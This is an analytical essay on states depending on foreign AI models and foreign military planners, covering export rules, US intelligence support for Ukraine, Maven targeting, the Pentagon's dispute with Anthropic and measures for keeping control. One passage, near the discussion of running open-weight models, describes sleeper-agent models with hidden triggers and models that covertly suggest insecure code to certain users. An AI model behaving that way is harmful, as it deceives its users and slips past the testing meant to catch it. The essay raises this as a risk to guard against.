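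Two exceptions in the draft count against the argument. It exempts open-weight models, which customers can copy and keep, so a government that later changed its mind could withhold only future versions. It also exempts lightweight models on users' own devices. These exceptions matter less to a customer that wants the strongest planner, if that planner is neither open-weight nor small. The ministry also intends to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced, so it should become easier for customers to hold their own copy of a model as it gets older.

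The American case shows that export law may not be the main reason a planner stays under foreign control. The United States no longer lists model weights as a controlled item, but Fable 5's weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls because the company sells access, not copies. That business decision exposed its customers to the June order. A change in export law would not give the fuel agency custody of a model whose developer refuses to hand it over.

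Unrestricted access can also end without any change in the written rules. Companies relied for years on BIS opinions that remote use of software was not an export, but Fable 5 still went offline. China's draft is more explicit about API access, but the ministry says it will adjust the catalogue over time. The fuel agency has no vote in either country and little chance of a quick remedy in court, so it should treat access under either system as permission that can end.

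Having custody of the model would not completely free the agency from export controls. A government can attach conditions to an export licence, and American controls can still apply to an item when its owner transfers it to someone else abroad. But enforcing such conditions against a foreign ministry is much slower than ordering a company to close an account, and the ministry could keep using the model while the two governments argued.

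## Who controls a military operation planned with foreign help?

Armies were carrying out operations planned by other countries long before language models could plan. The best-documented recent case is Ukraine, whose soldiers have fired American rockets at coordinates that American officers supplied. AI played little part in how the two sides shared decisions, so the case shows the effects of separating planning from acting, largely apart from the effects of AI.

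### Coordinates from Wiesbaden

The New York Times' *Key takeaways from United States’ secret military partnership with Ukraine* describes how the partnership worked at a US Army garrison in Wiesbaden, Germany. Each morning, American and Ukrainian officers agreed on priorities, such as a Russian unit or a type of equipment. Intelligence officers from the United States and its allies then searched satellite images, radio emissions and intercepted messages to find its position. An American-run operation called Task Force Dragon passed the coordinates, sorted by priority, to the Ukrainians, who fired. American officials avoided the word "targets" and said "points of interest" instead. The Americans withheld the evidence behind the coordinates to protect their sources.

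Some strikes began with a request from Ukrainian troops at the front. According to a February 2023 Washington Post report, relayed by the Daily Caller News Foundation, the troops roughly identified a place they wanted to hit. Their commanders took the request to American advisers in a nearby country, who usually sent back more precise coordinates. In these cases the executor proposed the strike, and the planner's side decided whether to supply the coordinates.

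Formally, Ukraine made every decision. According to The Atlas News, a US official told the Washington Post that Ukraine did not seek approval for its strikes and that the American role was advisory. But The Kyiv Independent's *Washington Post* (2023) reports that a senior Ukrainian official said his forces almost never launched the advanced rockets without American coordinates. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *WP* (2023) adds that they aborted strikes when Washington refused to provide coordinates. According to the New York Times investigation, Task Force Dragon vetted and oversaw virtually every strike in the war's first year by HIMARS, the truck-mounted launchers whose satellite-guided rockets reach about 80 kilometres.

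The American official said that using American coordinates ensured accuracy and saved scarce ammunition, which would mean the Ukrainians followed the advice because it was good. The Ukrainian official said the practice was meant to persuade Washington to keep supplying long-range weapons. In that case, the United States had something close to a veto, because it might have withheld the next delivery if Ukraine had fired without its coordinates. Both explanations may be true, and the public evidence does not show which mattered more.

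The United States also shaped Ukraine's options without refusing any particular strike. In spring 2024 it created an "ops box", an area of Russian territory for which its officers could give Ukraine precise coordinates. It later enlarged the box. Ukraine could still attack outside it with its own drones and information, but those attacks were harder to plan.

American influence was much weaker over the war's larger decisions. Before the 2023 counteroffensive, the partners held war games in Wiesbaden and agreed to focus on an assault towards the southern city of Melitopol. General Valery Zaluzhny, who commanded Ukraine's armed forces, supported this plan, but his subordinate Oleksandr Syrskyi wanted to concentrate on Bakhmut in the east. President Zelensky sided with Syrskyi and divided the troops and ammunition between two main fronts. The counteroffensive failed within months, though nobody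 can know whether the agreed plan would have succeeded.

Aghion and Tirole's model helps explain the difference. Ukrainian generals could judge a strategy and had one of their own, so their *E*, the chance of knowing which option was best, was high. Their *E* was lower for rocket strikes because they had no comparable way of finding a Russian command post far behind the front. Their foreign partner therefore had a lot of real control over individual strikes and rather little over the overall campaign.

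### A week without American intelligence

On 5 March 2025, days after Trump and Zelensky clashed at the White House, the United States restricted intelligence sharing with Ukraine. It had already suspended weapons shipments. Meduza (2025) cites a journalist's report that the intelligence restrictions covered targeting data for HIMARS and real-time information for long-range strikes inside Russia.

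After losing US intelligence, Ukraine still had its launchers and rockets and the right to fire them. According to AP's *Ukraine will struggle to strike targets inside Russia without US intelligence* (2025), experts thought the country could manage without new weapons for at least a few months, but losing the intelligence disrupted its operations immediately. The loss made Russian troops and ships harder to track and weakened the warning system for incoming missiles. France promised to continue sharing its intelligence, but Ukraine's other allies lacked the resources to replace what the United States had supplied. Just Security warned that Ukraine might now have a less clear picture of its targets.

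Mike Waltz, then the US national security adviser, said the United States could lift its pause on sharing intelligence with Ukraine once Zelensky showed enough willingness to discuss peace on Trump's terms. On 11 March, American and Ukrainian officials met in Jeddah and preliminarily agreed on a 30-day ceasefire. The next day, the director of national intelligence announced that the pause was over (The Kyiv Independent, *US resumes sharing intelligence with Ukraine, Gabbard confirms*, 2025).

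This was the same mechanism as in Romer and Rosenthal's referendums, where a worse fallback makes the other side's offer easier to accept. The United States did not need to change who had authority over the launchers. But it stopped sending intelligence and weapons at about the same time and resumed both after the same meeting, so the episode does not show how much the intelligence cut contributed by itself.

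### A pause that one side denies

In August 2026, *'Everybody loves a winner'* (Livingstone, 2026) described US data sharing with Ukraine as back at full strength while Ukrainian strikes hit Russia's oil industry. The Atlantic reported that month that the United States was still providing the data for free, and that Ukraine used it to plan attacks on military sites and energy infrastructure.

Two months later Washington wanted some of those attacks to stop. Trump had announced a deal to import Russian diesel, and on 11 October he declared an "energy ceasefire". Senior Ukrainian officials said nobody had told them about it in advance. Two Ukrainian officials told the Kyiv Independent that Washington would hold Kyiv responsible for any strikes on Russian energy infrastructure during the ceasefire. One official said that Americans had telephoned top military figures and threatened to end intelligence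 sharing and PURL, a scheme under which mainly NATO members pay for American weapons for Ukraine. *US threatens to cut intel sharing with Ukraine* (Rushton, 2026) reports that the scheme provided weapons worth 6.7 billion dollars in its first year.

Russian ballistic missiles then struck Kyiv on 12 October without the usual advance warning from Ukraine's partners. More arrived overnight, also without warning, and killed three people. The New Voice of Ukraine's *U.S. threatens to halt intelligence sharing if Ukraine continues striking Russian refineries* (2026) reports that on the following night partners again gave no warning of the first strike but did warn of the next three waves.

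Zelensky said the United States had stopped sharing the information for three days and then resumed. Secretary of State Marco Rubio replied, "There has been no pause" (AFP, *Rubio says no pause in US intel sharing with Ukraine*, 2026). American officials blamed weather and technical problems. *Why this U.S. intel cutoff was different* (Lastovyria, 2026) reports that Ukrainian experts doubted this because several systems had failed at once, including the military use of Starlink, an American satellite internet service. It also lists 19 October, after the reported restoration, as another day without early warnings. The failures are consistent with a deliberate cut but do not prove it.

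In October 2026 Ukraine had to decide whether to keep attacking refineries without knowing whether the missing warnings were a punishment or a fault, whereas in March 2025 it had known that it had lost the service and why. A ministry that uses a hosted AI model could face the same problem if its planning suddenly became slower or worse. Anthropic publicly announced the June 2026 suspension, but a government that wanted influence without a public quarrel might prefer a cut it could deny.

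As of late October the arrangement still worked, but its terms were less certain. Ukraine chose its targets and fired its weapons, while the United States supplied data that nobody else could fully replace. American officials had tried to rule out a whole class of targets, even though US data had helped Ukraine plan strikes on them.

### What Maven adds

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to have machine-learning software find objects in drone video. Its main product is now the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, an American data-analysis company. A strike that goes through it takes roughly these steps:

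1. The system puts satellite images, drone video, radar tracks and written reports on a shared map.
2. Image-recognition models mark possible objects of interest, such as a missile launcher.
3. An analyst accepts or rejects each mark and turns the accepted ones into proposed targets.
4. The software suggests which aircraft or artillery could hit each target, given their position, range and ammunition.
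5. A commander, usually with legal advice, approves or refuses the strike, and the order goes to the unit.

The intelligence officers in Wiesbaden carried out the second and third steps by searching images and intercepts for Russian positions and turning those positions into coordinates. CSET's 2024 study of the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps found that about 20 people using Maven could match a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This saving in staff explains much of Maven's appeal, but it also means that far fewer people examine the raw evidence.

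People can refuse a target at the third and fifth steps, but they have less power over what the software omits or ranks low. If the image-recognition model misses an air-defence radar, analysts get no mark to review. If the software ranks the artillery option below the aircraft, a hurried commander may not look any further. The models' settings and training can therefore influence an operation even when people approve every strike.

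On 25 March 2025, NATO completed the purchase of its own version for the command that runs its military operations. The alliance said it had taken only six months from defining its needs to buying the system, and it listed intelligence, targeting, planning and faster decisions among the uses. For most member states this is a foreign system. An officer from Portugal or Poland at a NATO headquarters may work with options generated by American software, even if their government has never bought anything from Palantir.

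### Three European answers to Palantir

Switzerland, which is neutral and not a NATO member, turned Palantir down. The Swiss magazine Republik reported in December 2025 that the company had approached the country's federal authorities for years without success. An internal army assessment had advised looking for alternatives, partly because American authorities might be able to obtain Swiss data and the army would probably depend on Palantir's specialists. Palantir disputed the account and went to court in Zurich to make the magazine publish a reply.

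Germany's armed forces have been more cautious than its police about using Palantir's software. Police in several states, including Hesse and Bavaria, use it, although in 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down the rules on automated data analysis in Hesse and Hamburg as too broad. Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, who heads the armed forces' cyber branch, told the newspaper Handelsblatt in 2026 that he did not expect the military to use Palantir for now, because he could not imagine giving a company's staff access to the national database.

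In September 2025 the United Kingdom's Ministry of Defence announced a partnership with Palantir to speed up military planning and targeting with tools already tested in Ukraine. The company promised to invest up to 1.5 billion pounds in Britain and to make London its European headquarters for defence. The ministry later gave it a contract worth about 240 million pounds, without competitive bidding, for continued licences and support. The ministry has said that its data remains sovereign and under its own control.

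The Swiss and German objections mostly concern observation and lock-in. Britain's assurance about data addresses observation but not lock-in, and a large contract awarded without competition to continue an existing system suggests that replacing Palantir would be difficult. None of the three publicly stated reasons deals with steering, meaning whether the software's proposals would suit the buyer's aims and rules. That is an odd omission for a targeting system, although armies may discuss steering in private.

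Britain's position is still defensible. A country that expects to fight alongside the United States gains more from software that connects to American headquarters than a neutral country would. If a country already depends on American satellites and missiles, as Ukraine does, adding American planning software may increase its dependence only slightly.

### Eighty-six seconds per target

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 gives some idea of the pace these systems allow. Newsweek reported in November that Maven had helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds.

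Suppose a careful check of a target takes one officer 30 minutes. Checking a thousand targets in a day would then take 500 hours of work, or 21 officers working all 24 hours. A large headquarters could find that many. If two people have to check each target separately and a lawyer has to spend another 30 minutes on it, the work would take 63 people, and more once they are given time to sleep. A small army using the same software might get just as many proposed targets but not have enough people to review them.

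The figure does not show how long anyone spent on each Iranian target, because staff may have prepared many of them weeks or months before the war. But early preparation is risky, since a building's use can change after someone approves it as a target. The pace matters most for targets that appear during the fighting, when reviewers have the least time. In the experiments on human review described earlier, people missed many faults even in plans for everyday errands.

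One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and excessive reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said he does not know what part, if any, Claude played. Without the Pentagon's findings, it is unclear whether the people involved had too little time, the wrong information or some other problem.

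### A state afraid of its planner's vendor

The Pentagon was trying to remove Claude while the model was reportedly helping the US military plan strikes. Although the Pentagon executes the plans and is one of the most powerful institutions in the world, it still feared that the company that makes Claude could interfere.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the court's account of the dispute. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national-security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

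On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems presented a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed as soon as practical and within 180 days. When governments worry about supply-chain risk, they usually have in mind suppliers that a hostile state could use for spying or sabotage. Anthropic is an American company, and the department objected to it because it insisted on conditions.

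In court, the government argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour before or during a military operation if the company decided that someone had crossed its red lines. Anthropic replied in a sworn statement that it had no back door or remote kill switch in the department's systems, and that it could not install an update without approval from the government and its cloud provider.

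If Anthropic's description is accurate, the company could not have shut Claude down in the middle of a battle. But Anthropic's training could still lead Claude to refuse certain tasks or handle them differently, whatever machine it ran on. The department already had to approve updates, so it could test each version for such behaviour before installing it, but no test covers every situation in a war.

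On 25 September a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The court found "ample support" for the department's conclusion about the risk, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). Judge Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Rao joined it and Judge Henderson dissented. The majority applied a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing and accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

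A federal court in California had reached a different result in August on a parallel designation under another law, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The two rulings do not necessarily conflict, because a government can act against a vendor for an unlawful reason even if the vendor poses a real risk.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the September ruling stood in the meantime. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*,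 Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because the full court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

The US government's reasoning applies even more strongly to a foreign vendor. If the ability to influence a model is enough to make an American company a risk to the American military, then Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir are risks to European militaries, however well they behave. A European buyer must also consider what the US government could order those companies to do, which was not part of the Pentagon's complaint.

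The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic and still buy frontier models from other American companies. But a European ministry that excluded every vendor on the same grounds would have very few left, and might have to accept a weaker planning model.

Vendor restrictions can also protect the people affected by a military operation, but whom they protect depends on their wording. Anthropic's rule on surveillance, as the court quoted it, covered Americans. It would not help a foreign government that feared American surveillance of its own citizens, though the prohibition on autonomous warfare might, since it was not limited to Americans.

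### Which state is responsible?

When an operation with a foreign planner breaks international law, the usual starting point for deciding which state must answer for it is a set of articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts treat many of them as binding custom.

A state that carries out an operation can hardly avoid responsibility for it. Its soldiers and officials are organs of the state, which is responsible for what they do in that role, regardless of who wrote the plan. Its defence ministry cannot transfer that responsibility to a foreign headquarters or a language model.

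It is harder to hold the state that helped with the planning responsible. Article 8 makes a state responsible for people, mainly private groups such as militias, who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. The leading case is the International Court of Justice's decision in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had financed, trained and supplied the Contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government. The court held that American participation in choosing the rebels' targets and planning their whole operation would still not be enough to make the United States responsible for all their violations. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the violations occurred.

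In 1999, the criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia proposed an easier test, which required proof of "overall control" of an organised armed group but not of control over each operation. The International Court of Justice rejected that test in 2007 for deciding whether a state is responsible for a group's acts, and kept its own stricter one.

Article 8 was not written for one state's army working with another's, so the relevant rule is Article 17, which covers a state that directs and controls another state in committing a wrongful act. The commission's commentary sets a high standard here too, since control means domination, and oversight or influence is not enough. Ukraine's rejection of the agreed plan in 2023 is strong evidence that the United States did not dominate the Ukrainian campaign. American officers could prevent many rocket strikes by withholding coordinates, but that is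 different from making Ukraine carry one out.

Article 16, on aid or assistance, fits military planning better. It applies when a state helps another commit a wrongful act, knows the circumstances that make the act wrongful, and would itself break the law by doing the same thing. Under the commentary, the helping state must also intend to make the wrongful act easier, and its help must contribute to the act. Lawyers disagree about how strictly to read the intent requirement and whether deliberately avoiding knowledge counts as knowing.

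Here is how the rules would apply to some hypothetical cases, assuming in each that the acting state broke the law:

| Who supplied the plan | Acting state | State on the planner's side |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign officers gave coordinates of a building they knew to be a working hospital | Responsible | Probably responsible for assistance |
| Foreign officers gave accurate coordinates of an ammunition depot, and the acting army used a far larger bomb than they expected | Responsible | Probably not responsible |
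| Foreign officers dictated the strike, and the acting army had no real ability to refuse | Responsible | Responsible for directing and controlling it |
| A private company's hosted model proposed the target | Responsible | Usually not responsible, unless it instructed the company or knowingly assisted |

A government does not become responsible for a company's plans merely by licensing its products or deciding which foreigners may use them. The June order to Anthropic covered who could have access to two models, but not what the models should propose. If a government secretly instructed a vendor to change the plans it supplied to a foreign army, Article 8 could apply because the vendor would be acting on state instructions. The foreign army would need evidence of the instruction, which might be almost impossible to obtain.

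The law of war places duties on planners as well. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires those who "plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. What is feasible depends on the time and information available. An army cannot safely plead lack of time if it chose a system that produces targets faster than its staff can check them. The United States has not joined the protocol, though it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

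These rules leave a gap when the executor knows much less than the planner. Suppose an army receives coordinates from a foreign partner without the evidence behind them, checks them as well as it can, and destroys a clinic that the partner had wrongly listed as a command post. Many lawyers would say the army broke no rule if its mistake was honest and reasonable. Article 16 then does not apply, because it requires a wrongful act by the state that received the help. The partner might still have breached its own duty to ensure respect for the Geneva Conventions. But proving that would require records of what its analysts knew about the building, which the partner holds.

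## What would give the executor more control?

The planner's side can withhold the service, see what the executor sends and steer the outcome through the options it offers. The fuel agency could limit these powers in several ways, but none would weaken all three by much, and each would require money or staff time or make the plans somewhat worse.

### A weaker planner kept ready

The agency's veto gives it more control when refusing a plan does less harm, so one measure is a second planner that the agency can run without anyone's permission. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* recommends a similar policy for countries, combining domestic models below the frontier with several deals to import the best models.

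How good the second planner must be depends on the task. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (2026), a memo based partly on a workshop held that June, notes that governments often fail to work out which uses need frontier AI and which need only "good enough" AI. A good enough model could probably allocate diesel under known rules, but finding flaws in a pipeline's control software before an attacker does may require the best model available.

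A fallback gets worse if nobody uses it, so the agency could use its domestic planner for real work one day a month. If the weaker planner wastes 10,000 euros of fuel a day, as in the earlier example, this practice costs 120,000 euros a year. In return, dispatchers learn the planner's faults, its prompts stay up to date, and the agency can measure how bad its fallback is. On other days, the hosted planner still receives the stock figures and writes the plan, so its supplier can observe and steer almost as much as before.

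A "domestic" planner may also depend on foreign models or chips. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) found that companies adapting AI to local languages still rely heavily on American open-weight models. Noetra, a Japanese project to build models for robotics and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). An American export ban could stop Japan from buying more of these chips, but those already installed would keep working, so dependence on foreign chips is less dangerous in a sudden crisis than dependence on a hosted model.

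### Foreign weights on domestic machines

The agency could also download a foreign open-weight model and run it itself, either as the fallback or as the main planner. How much capability it would lose depends on the gap between the best hosted and open-weight models.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap in days. Raschka takes an open-weight model's score on an index for comparing models over time and finds the first day a publicly available proprietary model had reached it. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, led all public models with 368. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

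Other estimates are larger. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026, roughly the difference in capability between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) finds a longer lag in hacking and computer defence. *How far behind are open models?* found, across 17 benchmarks, a lag of 8 to 10 months on those with private questions and 4 to 6 months on those with public ones, so public scores may make open-weight models look better than they are. Raschka also points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they have not released.

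The leading open-weight models are Chinese. CSET reports that Chinese models hold nine of the top ten places for quality among open models. The best American open model in Raschka's comparison, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind the hosted frontier. An agency that refuses to use Chinese models therefore falls about three months further behind the frontier than one that uses them.

Nobody abroad can switch off a copy of the model on the agency's own machines, or observe its use if those machines have no outside connection. The developer can still withhold future versions, and its government may influence that decision, as China's draft export rules show.

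Running the model on the agency's computers doesn't remove steering, because any bias learned in training is stored in the model's weights, the numbers it uses to calculate its outputs. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers to bring the outputs closer to what the developer wants. If it has taught the model to treat a port city as more important than an equally needy inland town, that preference is spread across billions of weights. The agency's computers do the same calculations with them as the developer's would, so the same request tends to produce the same kind of plan.

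*Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a Tony Blair Institute paper (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), warns of two deliberate versions of this problem. One is the "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. The other is a model that is more likely to suggest insecure code to its home country's adversaries. Ordinary testing may miss both, because the tester would have to guess the trigger or pose as one of those adversaries.

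Further domestic training can reduce a bias in the model, but the agency has to find the bias first, and developers disclose little that would help. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for its training data. Still, the weights stay fixed, so a correction for a known bias remains valid until the agency itself changes the model.

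The main cost is hardware. If each of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters takes up half a byte, the weights occupy 1.4 terabytes. Holding them in memory would take 18 Nvidia H100 chips, and processing requests would take more memory. A national agency could probably afford this, but it would also need staff to run the system.

### Planners from several countries

Using more than one supplier makes the agency less likely to lose every planner at once. Suppose each of two suppliers has a 10 per cent chance of cutting it off in a given year. The chance of losing both that year is 1 per cent if the risks are independent, but could be close to 10 per cent if both suppliers must obey the same government. Two American planners therefore offer much less protection than one American and one Chinese planner.

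Switching planners also has to be practical. ORF Middle East (2026) advises middle powers to focus on exit options and systems that work with different models, rather than on picking the right supplier. For the agency, this would mean keeping its tool descriptions and test cases in a form any planner can use.

Using more hosted planners lets more foreign companies observe the agency's data. The agency could send data on the northern depots to one planner and data on the southern depots to another, but neither planner could then propose moving fuel between north and south.

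Using several planners also weakens steering if their biases differ. When one plan supplies a clinic and another leaves it out, a duty officer knows what to check, but someone at home must still be able to decide between the plans. The Asset's *Access not ownership key to AI sovereignty outside US* similarly argues that diversification is not enough if a country relies on outsiders to interpret its most important information.

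### Sending less and deciding more

An abstract view of the data, like the one PlanTwin produces, reduces what the planner can observe but can make its plans worse. It can also prevent some kinds of steering. A planner that receives "region 4" instead of a name is less able to favour the region because of its name. But it can still undervalue every small depot at the end of a long road, because the agency has to include size and distance for the plan to work.

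The most direct measure against steering is to set goals and draw up rival options at home. Suppose the agency's staff write a plan that supplies 90 hospitals and 40 clinics, while the hosted planner produces one that supplies 98 hospitals and 22 clinics. If a hospital is worth two points and a clinic one, the staff's plan wins by 220 to 218. If a hospital is worth three points and a clinic still one, the planner's plan wins by 316 to 310. Because the weights decide which plan wins, the agency should set them itself before it reads either plan.

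The rival plan can be useful even if the agency usually chooses the planner's. If a clinic appears in the staff's plan but not in the planner's, comparing the two reveals an omission that a validator would miss. Staff who still write plans will also cope better if the planner becomes unavailable. But writing rival plans takes skilled people, and the agency may have hoped to need fewer of them by using AI. It could reduce the work by writing a rival plan for only one randomly chosen region each week.

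### A contract for access

A contract could require the supplier to give six months' notice before withdrawing a model, keep old versions available and announce every update. These promises would help against a supplier that changed its prices or lost interest in a small market, but they would not bind the supplier's government. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

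Microsoft and AWS, Amazon's cloud company, have promised to challenge in court any order to suspend their services in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues treat this promise as an implicit admission that the companies remain exposed to American jurisdiction. A lawsuit might eventually restore a service, but it would do little to help hospitals that need diesel this week.

Some governments can instead have a closed model's weights delivered to a secure site. In *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, a report on Australia's options, Merchant (2026) says this gives some protection against a sudden cut-off. But each new version needs fresh permission and another delivery, so she calls the weights a "depreciating asset".

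### The measures compared

| Measure | Withholding | Observing | Steering | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker domestic planner kept ready | Much weaker | Unchanged while the hosted planner does the daily work | Slightly weaker, if staff compare the two planners' proposals | Upkeep, and worse plans on practice days |
| Foreign open-weight model run at home | Removed for the copy held, but not for future versions | Removed if the machines are isolated | Remains, but the agency can test a fixed version | Hardware, staff and some capability |
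| Planners from different countries | Weaker | Stronger, if the planners are hosted | Weaker where their biases differ | Duplicate tests, prompts and approvals |
| Abstract view of the data | Unchanged | Weaker | Weaker only for biases that depend on hidden details | Less suitable plans |
| Goals and rival options from home | Slightly weaker, because staff keep their skills | Unchanged | Much weaker | Skilled staff and time |
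| Contract for assured access | Weaker for the company, but hardly for its government | Weaker if the contract limits how the company uses data | Slightly weaker, if the company must announce updates | Fees or political concessions |

The measures work best together. The fuel agency could rent a hosted planner for daily use, send it an abstract view, keep an open-weight model ready and have its own staff set the goals. The agency would still face some risk of being steered, mainly in regions where nobody had written a rival plan.

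### Building a frontier model with allies

Governments can aim higher than a single agency can. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, written just after the June order, asks what it would take for democracies outside the United States to build a frontier model of their own. His most likely founding members are the European Union, Canada and Australia. His rough estimate is 500 billion dollars over four years:

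- 275 to 300 billion for about three million advanced Nvidia chips and the data centres to hold them
- 80 billion for measures such as energy subsidies and payments to host regions, to keep voters on side
- 65 billion for staff, including many researchers hired from American laboratories
- 25 billion to buy existing AI companies and their technology
- 25 billion to obtain computing power until the new data centres open
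- about 16 billion for energy and access to foreign coding agents.

Leicht warns that his figures for chips and data centres could be far off and aims only for the right order of magnitude. He said in an interview with Reed (2026) that he expects every six months of delay to add about 100 billion.

The case for the project assumes that having the best model brings a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the United States is too unpredictable to rely on for it. Leicht argues that if both are true, a cheaper model that stays a few months behind doesn't solve the problem. It is too weak to replace frontier models when access to them is closed, and importing the best model costs less when access is open.

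This argument leaves out cases where access is open but a foreign government might close it. A second-best model is useful then because it weakens the threat, and Leicht accepts that such models slightly reduce American leverage. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* proposes that middle powers jointly fund an open model one or two steps behind the frontier to keep the market competitive and preserve their options.

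The strongest objection to the full project is that the US government, whose power it is meant to escape, could stop it before it produced anything. The project would need American chips and, at first, American coding agents. Leicht answers that the allies could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines and materials that American companies need. He doubts that any treasury would pay for such a speculative project and expects it not to happen. Even if the project succeeded, each member would depend on a model shared with its partners, who might disagree about who could use it.

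### Bargaining for access

A cheaper approach is to give the United States more to lose by cutting Australia off. Merchant argues that Australia should seek commitments from the US government, the leading laboratories and the American companies that build data centres in Australia. In return, Australia could offer processed gallium, sites and energy for training American models, and specialised national-security testing. The more the two countries depended on each other, the more politically damaging it would be for the United States to end Australia's access.

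Other countries also have assets, and *The Future's Not Set*, guywj's reply to Leicht, suggests that allies pool theirs before they consider spending 500 billion dollars. The Netherlands has ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. South Korea makes specialised memory, and Canada and Norway have energy. If the coalition failed to win access, its members could still build a model together.

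The best evidence against this strategy comes from the same reply, which concedes that ASML has given Europe almost no real leverage because the United States can retaliate through security, finance and trade. Stanford FSI's memo adds that a country may be able to use its leverage only once before the other side finds different suppliers. A coalition would have more to offer than the Netherlands alone, but Washington could make separate deals with its members.

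The US government might also object to the coalition itself. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, telling countries they cannot belong to both Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain alliance, and "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The immediate target appears to be a Chinese-led organisation, but the wording could also cover an independent group of allies. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

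Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) warns that siding with one power does not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. Britain is a close American ally, but the White House blocked British officials from testing advanced American models before reversing the decision in October, according to Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026).

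### Managed dependence

Merchant calls her plan "managed dependence". Others use similar ideas to argue for plans that depend less on a single bargain. Song and colleagues say that most countries should accept foreign frontier models while keeping enough domestic capacity for critical services such as health care and national security. They distinguish between negotiated dependence, which might include joint development or technology transfer, and buying a complete system that the country cannot modify or audit. Meinhardt and colleagues at Stanford similarly advise governments to widen their choices, for example by using open models, without losing access to the frontier.

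A large industry now sells products for this purpose. Meinhardt and colleagues examined "sovereign AI" offers from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI. By June 2026 they had found Nvidia "AI factories" (ready-made AI data centres) in 25 countries, and 18 partnerships under the OpenAI for Countries programme. Sovereign AI reportedly brings Nvidia about 30 billion dollars, or 14 per cent of its revenue.

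Meinhardt and colleagues found that these products provide some control. Governments can keep data inside the country, and some local developers have gained access to advanced chips for the first time. Microsoft lets customers hold their own encryption keys so that the company cannot read their stored data, but a hosted planner must still read a request to answer it. AWS has a separate European cloud run by staff who live in the EU, but Amazon still owns it, so Meinhardt and colleagues consider its legal protection narrower than that of a cloud owned by a local partner.

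They conclude that the products often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate, dependence". A country that builds on Nvidia's system may have to rewrite a lot of code to switch to another chipmaker. OpenAI's partners can adapt its models to local needs but cannot inspect or change the underlying system. Smaller companies that advertise sovereignty also rely on foreign chips, clouds or models. For an executor, most of these products reduce observation, and the fully disconnected ones also protect against a sudden cut-off. But none removes steering when the model comes from the same foreign developer.

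Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which published the study, discloses funding from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and AWS, and one of the study's authors consults for Google. The study's criticism of these companies' products is more credible because it goes against the funders' interests. Its advice to accept some dependence on American providers suits the funders better, though Song and colleagues reach much the same conclusion.

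The strongest objection to managed dependence is that it is a bet. Leicht told Reed that every strategy except building a frontier model relies on something going right, such as American policy becoming steadier or cheaper models staying close behind. A lag of three or four months suggests that cheaper models are staying close so far, at least to the models the public can use. If hosted models pull far ahead, or laboratories stop selling their best ones, a country's fallback could become useless for demanding work.

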